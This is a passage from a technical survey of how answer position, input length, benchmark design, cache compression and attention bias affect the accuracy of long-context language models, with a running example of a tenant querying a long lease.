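An analysis of what reasoning changed covered 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly in more positions with reasoning than without. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile contradictory documents in 38% of these questions. In 28%, it had cited documents but missed the most relevant one, and in the remaining 34% the cause was unclear. The first two are failures to compare documents, so it makes sense that more deliberation would help.

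Another possibility is that copying the relevant sentence into its notes lets the model answer without having to retrieve it from the middle of the input. Li and colleagues did not test this. Either way, the flatter curve requires the model to generate many more tokens per question.

### How many questions a test needs

A gap of only two or three points between the best and worst results could easily be due to chance. Even if position had no effect, noise would make the best of five results higher than the worst.

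A model with no position effect can still show a gap between positions by chance. Suppose it answers 90% of the questions consistently and has an even chance of being right on the other 10% each time the documents are reordered. Its average gap over five positions would be about 0.7 points with 2,655 questions, 1.6 points with 500, and 5.6 points with 40. The 500-question figure is not far from GPT-5.2's gap of 2.1 points.

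*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reran the 20-document test on 40 questions and found a position effect, which it presents only as descriptive evidence. With so few questions, a single changed answer moves accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

To tell a real position effect from noise, Ma and colleagues randomly shuffle each question's five results among the positions. This removes any position effect and shows how uneven noise alone would make a flat curve. They call a measured curve flat if it is no more uneven than that.

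The most systematic treatment is *Lost in the Evidence?*, a reproducibility study that Gabín, Perez and Parapar (2026) presented at the information-retrieval conference SIGIR. They drew repeated subsets of questions of different sizes and checked when the trends became stable. The choice of questions was a major source of variation, and small sets could hide or exaggerate the effect of document order. This may explain some of the contradictory reports about whether newer models still have the problem. One laboratory could find no effect with 50 questions and another could find a large effect with a different 50, even if their models behave identically.

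### Real search results

Gabín and colleagues first chose question sets large enough to give stable results. They then retested position effects in current models, before letting a search system choose the documents. The effects of document order and of the number of documents depended strongly on the quality of the search and on the model. Conclusions from idealised tests, in which the researcher moves a single answer passage around, did not always hold when a search system chose the documents.

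Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) had found something similar in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model search results to answer from.) In controlled tests, moving the answer passage changed accuracy by up to about 5 points. For instance, with five passages and only weak distractors, Qwen2.5-7B scored between 79.0% and 82.7%.

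They then took the top five passages from a real search and put the highest-ranked ones in the positions where each model had done best. Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.7% with this arrangement and 71.0% with a random order. Llama 3.3 70B scored 74.3% and 74.6%, respectively. None of the arrangements they tried scored significantly differently from a random order.

Their explanation is that a good search engine also ranks misleading passages highly. More than 60% of the questions had at least one strongly distracting passage in the top ten, and such passages do the most harm at the start or the end. Moving the top results to the best positions therefore helps the right passage on some questions and the wrong one on others. The position bias remains, but developers can gain little from it by reordering passages. Keeping out distractors could help more. In the controlled test, a single strong distractor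 in fifth place lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by about 7 to 8 points, roughly twice the effect of position.

### From 20 documents to a long contract

A flat curve over 20 documents is encouraging for a search assistant that passes 20 short passages to a model, but it is much weaker evidence about the 80-page lease. Twenty documents of the 2023 size total about 3,000 tokens, which is about an eighteenth of the lease's 53,000 tokens and 0.3% of a one-million-token window. The answer passage in such a test is never more than about 3,000 tokens from the question, while page 40 of the lease is about 26,000 tokens away.

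A model can be about equally accurate wherever the answer appears in a short input, but not in a longer one. Liu and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, which has a separate component that reads the input in both directions. On inputs within the 2,048 tokens it had seen in training, its accuracy differed by 1.9 points between the best and worst answer positions. On longer inputs, its accuracy dropped when the answer was in the middle. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Vicuna-7B with a 16,000-token window until it was about equally accurate at every answer position among 20 documents. With 30 documents, the same model's accuracy rose from 63.9% when the answer passage came first to 73.7% when it came last.

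The worst position may also depend on how much of the context window the input fills. Veseli and colleagues tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They placed a short relevant text at the beginning, middle or end of unrelated text, and the input filled between 6% and 100% of each model's window. The dip in the middle was strongest when the input took up no more than half of the window. Beyond that, the start lost its advantage but the end did not, so accuracy increasingly depended on how close the relevant text was to the end. In a contract that nearly fills the window, a model could be more likely to miss a clause on page 1 than one on page 40.

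The share of the context window that the input fills can't be the whole explanation, though. The 20 documents in the 2023 test filled 72% of the standard GPT-3.5-Turbo's window and 18% of the 16,000-token version's. Yet accuracy varied with the answer's position in almost the same way for both models, and was by far the highest when the answer was at the start. The effect could depend on the length of the texts used in training, since a provider may set the advertised limit for commercial reasons.

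Accuracy can also stay the same while the right answer becomes less probable, as long as it remains the most probable answer. A superseded draft in the annex might then cause the model to answer wrongly when the clause is on page 40 but not when it is on page 1.

Current models have larger position effects on tasks harder than looking up one fact. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models many items to process in a single input and varied the position of the items with the most common label. The gap between the best and worst order was at least 40 points for every model, and more than half of the models did worst when those items were in the middle. In *MGAL*, accuracy was lowest in the middle on word and paragraph tasks, but most models did best there when filling in a missing sentence. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports drops in the middle on reasoning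 tasks at 64,000 tokens, a little more than the length of the lease.

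## What long-context benchmarks test, and what their averages hide

Most benchmarks for long inputs give a model one score per input length, averaged over all positions and often over several tasks. Such an average can't show a position effect. If a model is right 95% of the time about pages 1 and 80 of a lease but only 50% of the time about page 40, it averages 80%, the same as a model that is right 80% of the time on all three pages. The score also depends on how hard the needed text is to find, which varies widely between benchmarks.

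### Why needle tests are easy

Needle tests became popular after Greg Kamradt published one on GitHub in 2023. His needle was a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco, hidden in essays by the investor Paul Graham. He asked models what the best thing to do in San Francisco was, so they only had to find the same words in the text.

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap as the share of the question's words that also occur in the relevant text. For Kamradt's test, the share is 0.905. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) adds that a needle is easier to retrieve because it is unrelated to the text around it.

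Real questions often share fewer words with the text that answers them. Suppose a lease says, "The lessee shall provide ninety days' written notice of termination." A tenant who asks how many days' notice she must provide repeats several of these words. If she asks when to tell the landlord that she is moving out, she repeats hardly any, and the clause is one of hundreds in the same style.

### RULER: more kinds of task

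*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) kept the artificial text but made the tasks harder. Its 13 tasks include finding one needle among similar ones, listing the most common words, and answering questions from a mixture of relevant and irrelevant paragraphs. In another task, the line "VAR X1 = 12345" appears somewhere in the filler, followed later by "VAR X2 = X1" and "VAR X3 = X2". The model has to follow this chain to list every variable with the value 12345.

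In 2024, nearly all the models tested were almost perfect on the plain needle test but did worse on RULER as inputs grew. GPT-4's average fell from 96.6% at 4,000 tokens to 81.2% at 128,000, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 96.5% to 66.6%. These models are long out of date, but how they failed is still informative.

A benchmark average can hide very different kinds of failure. Yi-34B, for example, averaged 77.3% at 128,000 tokens. On one word-counting task at that length, more than 80% of its output was text copied from the worked example at the start of the prompt. When Hsieh and colleagues filled a 256,000-token input entirely with other needles, the model's accuracy was about 40 points lower than in the easier version, and it often returned a value located near the correct one in the input.

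RULER's published scores also don't show how performance varies with position, because Hsieh and colleagues report a single number for each length. They list the lack of position control as a limitation, although *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* classes RULER among the benchmarks that treat position as a main variable.

### NoLiMa: fewer shared words

Modarressi and colleagues reduced the word overlap between question and needle to 0.069. In one of their needles, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The needle doesn't contain the word "Dresden", so a model has to connect the opera house to the city to answer. In 2025, GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short inputs and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

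*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports more recent scores for small models, testing the same two models on NoLiMa and on a question-answering task from RULER. The table shows their accuracy in percent before any of the paper's proposed changes.

| Test | Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
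| RULER questions | Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| NoLiMa | Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| NoLiMa | Qwen3-4B | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |

On the RULER questions, both models keep almost 90% of their accuracy as the input grows from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. On NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B loses more than half of its accuracy and Qwen3-4B loses nearly all of it. Some of the low scores at 4,000 tokens may occur because the models lack a necessary fact, such as the location of the opera house. But this can't explain the decline with length, because only the amount of filler changes.

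The choice of filler affects NoLiMa scores too. *UNREAL* (2026) found that passages a search system had retrieved for the question lowered scores more than the same number of random passages did. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extended NoLiMa's inputs to a million characters and required models to cite the needle as well as answer. The citation helps identify lucky guesses, but it doesn't prove that the cited sentence caused the answer.

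Comparable scores for the largest current models are scarce, partly because developers have stopped featuring these tests. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* checked the official documents for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in May 2026. None listed a needle test, RULER or any of five other long-context benchmarks in its main results, though all four listed tests of coding and software tool use.

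### Chroma's report: similarity, distractors and shuffled text

Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, at eight input lengths for *Context Rot* (2025). It varied the needle, the distractors and the filler separately. One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The needle was a statement that the classmate had recommended writing every week. The distractors included the best tip from a college professor and the worst tip from the classmate.

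Accuracy fell faster with length when the needle resembled the question less. Even one distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. When they failed, Claude models tended to respond that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. A plain accuracy score counts both as errors, although a tenant asking about a notice period would much rather learn that the model couldn't find it than get a wrong answer.

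Models did better when Chroma randomly shuffled the filler's sentences than when the filler was coherent prose. This is surprising because a stray sentence about writing advice might be expected to stand out more in a coherent essay. Chroma suggests that the structure of the text may affect attention, but it did not measure attention.

In its test of needle–question similarity, Chroma placed the needle at 11 positions and found no notable effect of position. Position did matter when the same models had to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it. They put the different word in the right place most often when it came near the beginning.

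### The Context Rot Evaluation: a maths problem among other maths problems

The Context Rot Evaluation, the experiment in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, varied position, filler and length together. Nine models had to solve a school maths problem placed in the middle or at the very end of an input of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. The rest of the input was filler: other maths problems with worked solutions, the same kind of problems without solutions, or neutral prose from Wikipedia and the news. Each combination used 50 problems.

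The table shows accuracy at 64,000 tokens, first with the problem at the end and then with it in the middle. The paper gives no results with neutral prose for the last four models, which are the newer ones.

| Model | Solved problems | Unsolved problems | Neutral prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% → 0% | 92% → 4% | 90% → 58% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% → 8% | 98% → 4% | 98% → 100% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% → 56% | 82% → 34% | 86% → 72% |
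| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% → 98% | 98% → 76% | 98% → 96% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98% → 92% | 96% → 60% | 98% → 96% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% → 68% | 84% → 30% | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% → 98% | 100% → 50% | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% → 96% | 100% → 82% | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% → 96% | 98% → 64% | – |

MiMo-v2-Flash's score fell 88 points when the problem was moved to the middle of solved problems, but rose two points in the middle of neutral prose. Three of the four newer models' scores barely changed among solved problems, but all four fell by 18 to 54 points among unsolved ones. Each figure is based on 50 problems, so the margin of error is about 14 points either way when a model is right about half the time.

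Many of the wrong answers were correct for a different problem in the input. In the five older models, 76% of the errors in the middle position matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% at the end. Some of these matches are coincidences, because if an unsolved problem takes 80 tokens, a 64,000-token input contains about 800 of them, and a wrong answer such as 12 will probably match one by chance. But chance does not explain Qwen2.5-7B's errors among solved problems at 8,000 tokens, which all matched the answer to the last problem in the input.

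This pattern suggests that Qwen was answering a different problem rather than losing track of the one it was trying to solve. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on how the prompt identifies the problem to solve, and the paper doesn't include the prompt or describe any marking. There must have been some cue, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro couldn't have picked the right problem from hundreds of unsolved ones 82% of the time by luck. A missing solution is a cue only when the filler problems are solved, which could explain why the newer models did well with solved filler and badly with unsolved filler.

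Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models to within four points of their normal accuracy at 8,000 tokens. The paper describes this as consistent with an effect of position, but it is equally consistent with confusion about the task, since the last problem in the input is now the one to solve. Repeating the problem in the middle instead of at the end raised Kimi k2.5's accuracy from 40% to 92% when the other problems in the input were unsolved. The repetition may have helped simply by making one problem stand out from the rest.

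The paper acknowledges that interference from question-like filler could explain its results with unsolved problems. Its tests with multiple-choice science questions also suggest that such filler confuses models. When the filler consisted of unsolved questions, three models scored 28 to 46 points lower than without filler, even though the target question was at the end.

Neutral prose avoids this ambiguity because the context then contains only one problem to solve. With neutral prose, three of the five models tested stayed within four points of their accuracy with the problem at the end, at every length. Qwen2.5-7B lost about 30 points at both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, and the loss persisted in a second run with different random choices. This is the experiment's best evidence for a position effect, although Qwen2.5-7B is a small, older model.

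The experiment also moved the question along with the facts, unlike the 20-document experiments, which kept the question at the end and moved only the answer passage. A tenant who types her question after the lease is also putting the question at the end. Moving both is more like pasting in a long email thread with a request buried halfway down.

### DeepSeek-V4: when a few tokens make a difference

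Some position effects are too fine to show up in any test that compares the beginning, middle and end of the context. When a model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This cache becomes very large for long inputs. DeepSeek-V4 saves memory by combining neighbouring tokens into shared entries. Each entry summarises a window of eight tokens, and a new window starts every four tokens, a distance called the stride.

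Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Periodic Weak Spots*, a study from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, found that accuracy depends on where a token falls relative to these windows. They define a token's phase as

$$\text{phase} = t \bmod S,$$

where *t* is the token's position and *S* is the stride. With a stride of 4, the tokens at positions 26,000 and 26,004 both have phase 0, and the token at 26,001 has phase 1. Adding one token at the start of the input changes the phase of everything after it.

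To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues built 128,000-token prompts containing 16,000 key–value pairs and asked for the value of one key. Each key and each value was a single token. They shifted the pairs by only a few tokens at a time, so the key stayed near the middle of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each phase, pooled across positions. The study also divided the positions into eight groups, and the last column gives the largest gap in accuracy between any two of them.

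| Model | Phase 0 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, base version | 44 | 70 | 65 | 31 | 40.2 points |
| V4-Flash, final version | 81 | 89 | 99 | 96 | 19.1 points |
| V4-Pro, base version | 62 | 90 | 80 | 57 | 34.8 points |
| V4-Pro, final version | 78 | 90 | 92 | 79 | 14.8 points |
| V4.1-Flash, final version | 95 | 90 | – | – | 6.1 points |

A base version has had only the initial training on text. The further training that turns it into an assistant narrowed the gaps but didn't close them. V4.1-Flash has a stride of 2, so it has only two phases.

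The effect also appeared in ordinary code. Zhu and colleagues gave the base version of V4-Flash an excerpt from DeepSeek's own program that stopped partway through "FP8", the name of a number format. They put a decorative comment before the excerpt and lengthened it one equals sign at a time. The model switched between preferring the correct "8" and the incorrect "32" in a pattern that repeated every four tokens. Across four kinds of comment, it preferred "32" in 28 of 64 versions. DeepSeek-V3.1, which doesn't combine tokens in this way, preferred "32" in four.

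### Models trained from scratch

DeepSeek-V4 differs from its predecessor in many ways, so this comparison can't prove that compression is the cause. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained small models with the Qwen3-0.6B architecture, changing little except the compression, and trained others with ordinary attention as controls. The test used 64 animal-name pairs.

Every compressed model had strong and weak phases, with gaps of up to 78 points, compared with at most 6.1 points in the ordinary models. With eight-token windows, strides of 4, 6 and 8 gave patterns that repeated about every 4, 6 and 8 tokens, so the period follows the stride, not the window size. The pattern remained without RoPE, and also when the model averaged the tokens in each window instead of learning how to combine them.

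Two models, one with compression and one without, had nearly identical average accuracy. At its worst position, however, the compressed model was right 9.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% for the ordinary one.

In the model with windows of eight tokens and a stride of eight, accuracy varied by more than 50 points among phases 0 to 6, where each key was in the same window as its value. A window boundary separates the two only at phase 7, so this separation can't explain that variation.

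### Heads that specialise in certain phases

Zhu and colleagues then disabled heads to see which phases depended on them. They replaced a head's output at the end of the prompt with its average over many other prompts, which removes whatever is specific to the current one. In the ordinary model, disabling an important head reduced accuracy by a similar amount wherever the key was. In the compressed model, disabling some heads reduced accuracy at only a few phases, which differed from head to head. The base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a similar pattern that repeated every four tokens.

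Learned weights called gates explain part of this specialisation. They set how much each token contributes to a compressed entry:

$$\hat{K} = \sum_{i=0}^{W-1} \alpha_i\, C_i h_i, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{W-1} \alpha_i = 1.$$

Here *W* is the number of tokens in the window, $h_i$ is the vector of token *i*, $C_i$ is a learned matrix, and $\alpha_i$ is the gate's weight. The model computes a compressed value in the same way. If one token has a weight of 0.7 and the other seven share the remaining 0.3, the entry mostly reflects that token.

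All the gates started out nearly even, but during training some came to favour the same positions in every window. Layer 14 favoured early tokens, layer 10 middle ones and layer 9 late ones, and disabling each layer's head did the most harm at the phases its gate favoured. When Zhu and colleagues shifted the positions the gates favoured by one to three places in five models, the accuracy pattern within the window largely shifted with them. This is good evidence that the gates help cause the differences, but it doesn't explain the weakness at window boundaries.

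Zhu and colleagues proved that the best strategy for a simplified model is to favour some tokens before the question appears. A head that keeps one token can match a later question strongly, while a head that mixes all the tokens in a window keeps too little of each to match it well. Accuracy then depends on whether other heads cover the remaining tokens.

Compression also makes attention weights harder to interpret. In these models, a single weight can apply to an entry that blends eight tokens, so the weight alone doesn't show which of them the head used.

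For the lease, the risk is greatest when an answer depends on a single token, such as the number in the notice clause. A clause that repeats its meaning over many tokens might survive a weak phase better, but the retrieval test didn't cover this. The models in that test also had to answer without reasoning first.

### What a test must hold fixed to isolate position

Suppose the answer passage has *p* tokens, with *t* tokens before it and *d* tokens between it and the question. The text before the question then has a length of

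$$N = t + p + d.$$

Changing one of *t*, *d* and *N* always changes at least one of the others. Moving the notice clause from page 1 to page 40 adds 26,000 tokens before it and removes 26,000 after it. If accuracy falls, the cause could be the distance from the start or the distance to the question. A researcher should keep *N* fixed to measure the position effect, then repeat the test at other lengths to find out which distance matters. For example, placing 0, 26,000 and 52,000 tokens before the clause, and always 26,000 after it, varies the length while keeping the distance to the question the same.

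The question should stay in the same place across prompts and state the task unambiguously. In the Context Rot Evaluation, researchers could number the problems and end every prompt with an instruction to solve a specific one, such as problem 57. If accuracy still fell for problems in the middle, confusion about which problem to solve would be a much less likely explanation.

Moving the answer passage also shifts some of the other text, even when the documents stay the same. Zhu and colleagues had this problem on a small scale, because padding at the start changed the phase of all the pairs at once. When they tested their own models again with varied gaps between pairs, the distractors no longer moved in step with the target, but the weak phases remained. For larger moves, a researcher can shuffle the distractors independently of the answer passage and average over several orders.

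Tests of models that compress their cache also need to control for phase. When the stride is 4, a test that places the needle at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens always gives it phase 0. In the retrieval test, the base version of V4-Flash was right 44% of the time at that phase, and one extra token at the start would have raised this to 70%. To isolate phase, Zhu and colleagues kept the prompt length and the question's position fixed, and gave every group of positions the same average depth. To measure depth instead, a researcher can repeat each depth at all four phases and average the results. With 100 questions and ten depths, that takes 4,000 runs.

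## Attention that follows position instead of relevance

Position bias in attention is a tendency to give some positions more attention whatever text stands there. To measure it, researchers shuffle the documents in the input many times and average the attention that each slot receives:

$$b(k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m(k),$$

where $a_m(k)$ is the average attention weight per token of whichever document is in slot *k* in the *m*-th input. Over many shuffles, every slot holds relevant and irrelevant documents equally often. If attention depended only on content, all slots would have the same average. Because the formula covers only the documents, an attention sink at the start of the instructions doesn't distort it.

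Too little attention to the middle positions could explain the lost-in-the-middle effect. To test this, researchers also have to shift attention between positions and check whether accuracy changes.

### A U-shaped profile

In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) gave Vicuna-7B the 20-document question-answering task from 2023 and averaged its attention over all layers and heads. Documents near the beginning and the end got more attention than those in the middle, even when the researchers shuffled the documents. Content still mattered, because the passage containing the answer got noticeably more attention in position 10 than a random document did there.

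The study then examined 712 wrong answers that the model gave when the answer passage was in slot 10. The answers resembled the first document most, even after the documents were shuffled. Resemblance was measured by shared words, with rare words given more weight. In 74% of cases, the document most similar to the answer was among the ten that received the most attention, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that the model answered from whichever text it attended to most.

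### Subtracting a dummy document

Hsieh and colleagues proposed that the attention on a document is the sum of its relevance and a bias that depends only on its slot:

$$\text{Attn}(x, k) = \text{rel}(x) + \text{bias}(k) + \varepsilon,$$

where *x* is the document, *k* its slot and ε is noise. They checked this on 100 questions. If one document got more attention in slot *k* than in slot *l*, a second document did too in 83% of comparisons. If one document got more attention than another in the same slot, it also did so in a different slot in 72% of comparisons. Chance would give 50% for both.

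"Found in the Middle" (Hsieh et al., 2024) removes this positional bias by putting the same dummy document in each slot in turn and measuring the attention it receives. The dummy's relevance never changes, so any variation in its attention comes from the slot. Subtracting the dummy's attention from that of a real document in the same slot leaves the real document's relevance plus a constant.

Suppose the input is three equally long clauses from the lease, and the tenant asks about notice. The first three rows of this invented example give the average weight per token, in units of 0.00001.

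| | Rent clause, slot 1 | Notice clause, slot 2 | Parking clause, slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed attention | 42 | 20 | 36 |
| Dummy in the same slot | 40 | 10 | 35 |
| Difference | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Share of attention before | 43% | 20% | 37% |
| Share of attention after | 15% | 73% | 12% |

The notice clause gets the least attention but exceeds the dummy by the most. To turn the differences $d_k$ into new shares, the method applies a softmax:

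$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\exp(d_k/t)}{\sum_l \exp(d_l/t)}.$$

The temperature *t* sets how strongly attention concentrates on the highest-scoring document. The table uses the paper's value of 0.00005, which is 5 in these units. The total attention on the documents stays the same.

A model in which relevance and bias multiply fits about as well as one in which they add up, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.76 in Hsieh and colleagues' check. The choice of model can change the ranking, because correcting for a bias that multiplies means dividing by the dummy's attention instead of subtracting it. If the rent clause had received 52 instead of 42, subtraction would rank it first (12 against 10), but division would still rank the notice clause first (2.0 against 1.3).

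Subtracting the effect of position made attention a much better guide to relevance. With the answer passage in the middle of 20 documents, raw attention ranked it among the top three 21% of the time, barely above the 15% expected by chance. Corrected attention did so 68% of the time. So averaged attention can be a poor guide partly because it mixes relevance with position, and some of the information about relevance can be recovered. However, the correction takes a lot of compute because it needs an extra run of the model for every slot.

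### Did accuracy follow?

Hsieh and colleagues then made the models use the corrected attention while answering. They changed all heads in the last 16 of 32 layers, because changing early layers could make the output unstable. They used the Google questions from the 2023 study and SynthWiki, a dataset from *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2023). SynthWiki's documents are short biographies of invented people, so a model can't have learned the answers in training.

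The table shows accuracy in percent with 20 documents, before and after the correction, by the slot of the answer passage.

| Questions and model | First | Tenth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Vicuna-7B | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 |
| Google, Tulu-2-7B | 56.9 → 57.2 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 61.5 |
| SynthWiki, Vicuna-7B | 53.7 → 57.8 | 43.6 → 51.2 | 60.2 → 68.8 |
| SynthWiki, Tulu-2-7B | 80.4 → 82.2 | 60.3 → 75.2 | 95.8 → 96.1 |

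Accuracy rose by 8 to 15 points when the answer was in the middle. The documents and their order stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the original attention was part of the problem. The only loss in the table was Vicuna's on the Google questions when the answer came first, which is what you would expect if excess attention on the first slot had been helping it there.

But the correction also helped when the answer wasn't in the middle. Tulu gained 15 points on the Google questions with the answer in the last slot, as much as any model gained in the middle. The gap between the best and worst slots shrank by about 40% in the first and last rows, but it shrank by only 3 points in the second and grew by a point in the third. Some of the gain could come from concentrating attention on a few documents, which would reduce the influence of distractors wherever the answer is. Sharpening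 the attention without subtracting the dummy would help separate the two effects.

The correction skipped half the layers and estimated the bias imperfectly, so the remaining gaps don't prove that position also matters for some other reason. Both models also date from 2023. *The Cost of Context* (2026) found that existing corrections did not flatten the attention on text enough in newer models that read images as well as text.

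### Attention in right and wrong answers

Another way to look for misplaced attention is to compare right answers with wrong ones. In *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, Hutter, Rau and colleagues did this for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion). For every position of the answer passage, they averaged a middle layer's attention over heads and answer tokens, then recorded which document got the most.

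With random distractors, TinyLlama's attention closely followed the answer passage when it answered correctly. When it answered incorrectly, it usually attended most to the first document. It was also generally most accurate when the answer passage came first, which is consistent with its attention to the first document.

Llama 2's attention followed the answer passage among five random documents whether its answer was right or wrong. Its errors in this setting evidently weren't caused by attending to the wrong document, at least judging by this layer. Position also hardly affected accuracy, which fell by about 1% on Google questions when the answer passage moved from first to last. With distractors retrieved by a search system, the same move lowered accuracy by about 12%, and attention followed the answer passage less closely.

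These results fit claim 3 for some errors and not for others. They can't establish it for any, because a question worded so that the model can't tell which passage is relevant may cause it both to attend to the wrong passage and to answer wrongly. Attention and accuracy also didn't always match. With retrieved distractors, TinyLlama attended more to the last document but still did best when the answer came first. Hutter and colleagues caution against treating attention as the cause.

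*Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026) describes a clearer mismatch between attention and output in a model that had to pick the right image from several. Attention peaked at the correct image, in position 4, but the output favoured position 3. The example is an average of only five cases, but it illustrates how a position bias could arise after the model has attended to the right place.

### The attention basin

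Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Basin*, found the U-shaped profile in ten models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. The U shape disappeared when they removed the punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]" from 20 documents. They conclude that models detect that the documents form a set and attend most to the start and end of that set, rather than to the start and end of any text.

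Another explanation is that the removed tokens had been receiving much of the attention. In the AttnTrace experiments, attention within a passage often concentrated on full stops, so deleting them could change the profile even if models don't recognise sets of documents. Either way, a profile measured on 20 labelled documents may not apply to a continuous lease with numbered clauses.

To connect attention with accuracy, Yi and colleagues put two relevant documents and one irrelevant one in all six possible orders. Models did better in the orders where the relevant documents got the most attention. But changing the order changes both position and attention, so the comparison doesn't show which one affected accuracy. Yi and colleagues also derive that attention to the right document raises the probability of the right answer. The derivation assumes much of its conclusion, because it takes as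 given that each document contributes independently and that the right one pushes the output towards the answer.

The paper's practical method, AttnRank, measures a model's attention profile once, using the first layer, and then puts the documents a search system ranks highest in the positions that get the most attention. With five documents per question, its accuracy on HotpotQA averaged 44.7%, compared with 42.6% for a random order and 43.6% for putting the best document last. On a second set of questions, 2WikiMultiHopQA, it beat putting the best document last by only 0.2 points.

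These small gains are weak evidence about how much attention matters, because the reordering barely changed attention. In nine of the models, the average attention weight on relevant documents rose by about 6%, from 0.0222 with a random order to 0.0236 after reordering.

### Sorting documents by attention

In 2023, Peysakhovich and Lerer used a model's attention to reorder documents. They tested three small Llama-based models on SynthWiki inputs of up to 30,000 tokens, or about 180 biographies. The models attended most to the documents nearest the question and, to a lesser degree, to the first ones. But they still gave the answer passage much more attention than a distractor in the same position, even when they failed to use that passage.

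Attention sorting takes advantage of this:

1. Run the model until it produces the first token of its answer, and add up the attention on each document over all layers and heads.
2. Sort the documents so that the one with the most attention comes last.
3. Repeat if necessary, then generate the answer from the new order.

A single sort may move a distant answer passage only as far as the middle, where it gets more attention in the next round. At 30,000 tokens, repeated sorting more than doubled the accuracy of the two weaker models. The third model, which had additional training on long question-answering tasks, needed only two rounds and matched Claude-2.

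Sorting reorders all the documents without changing the attention mechanism. It moves the answer passage closer to the question and changes the text around it, so the gain is evidence that position matters but not that attention is the reason. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried changing attention directly by keeping only the largest weights. This seriously harmed the models, which had not been trained that way.

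They warned that sorting could promote distractors that resemble the answer passage, and Hsieh and colleagues' comparison supports this for one model, Tulu. On SynthWiki, whose distractors are random, sorting raised Tulu's average accuracy over the three slots from 78.8% to 94.2%, while the dummy correction raised it to 84.5%. On the Google questions, whose distractors came from a search system, sorting lowered accuracy from 46.3% to 44.6%, while the correction raised it to 53.9%.

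### Why correcting the bias doesn't replace repeated sorting

If sorting must be repeated only because position distorts the attention scores, correcting the scores first should make one sort enough. Tang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (June 2026). An automated research system designed and ran the experiments and wrote the paper, which the human authors reviewed.

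Nearly all the documents in a SynthWiki input are distractors, so the method can estimate the bias at each position without a dummy document. It sets aside the few documents with the most attention and uses the rest for the estimate. It then subtracts this estimate from the attention or divides the attention by it. The table gives accuracy in percent on 600 questions with inputs of about 28,000 tokens.

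| Model | No sorting | One sort | One corrected sort | Five sorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | 72.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k | 35.8 | 47.2 | 55.8 | 70.7 |

The first model did not need the correction, because one ordinary sort already moved the answer passage to position 165 out of 166 on average. In the YaRN model, which strongly favours recent text, the correction closed only 37% of the gap between one sort and five. That figure may be too high, because the method's settings were chosen on the same questions used for the final test.

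Tang and colleagues did not determine what the later sorts add. Distance may weaken the signal of relevance itself, so that a faraway answer passage barely stands out from its neighbours. Subtracting the bias wouldn't restore that signal, but sorting again could help because it measures attention after the passage has moved closer. In that case, relevance and position wouldn't simply add up the way they do in Hsieh and colleagues' formula.

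### Raising attention to the middle

A more direct test leaves the documents in place and raises attention to a whole region. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, did this with a method named SEKA on three Qwen3 models, using 30 passages per question. SEKA changes the key *k* of each selected token before the model computes any attention scores:

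$$k' = k + g\,P k.$$

The matrix *P* picks out the part of the key that tends to change when a text becomes relevant to the question, and *g* sets the strength of the boost. The method applies the boost only to heads whose keys respond strongly to relevance.

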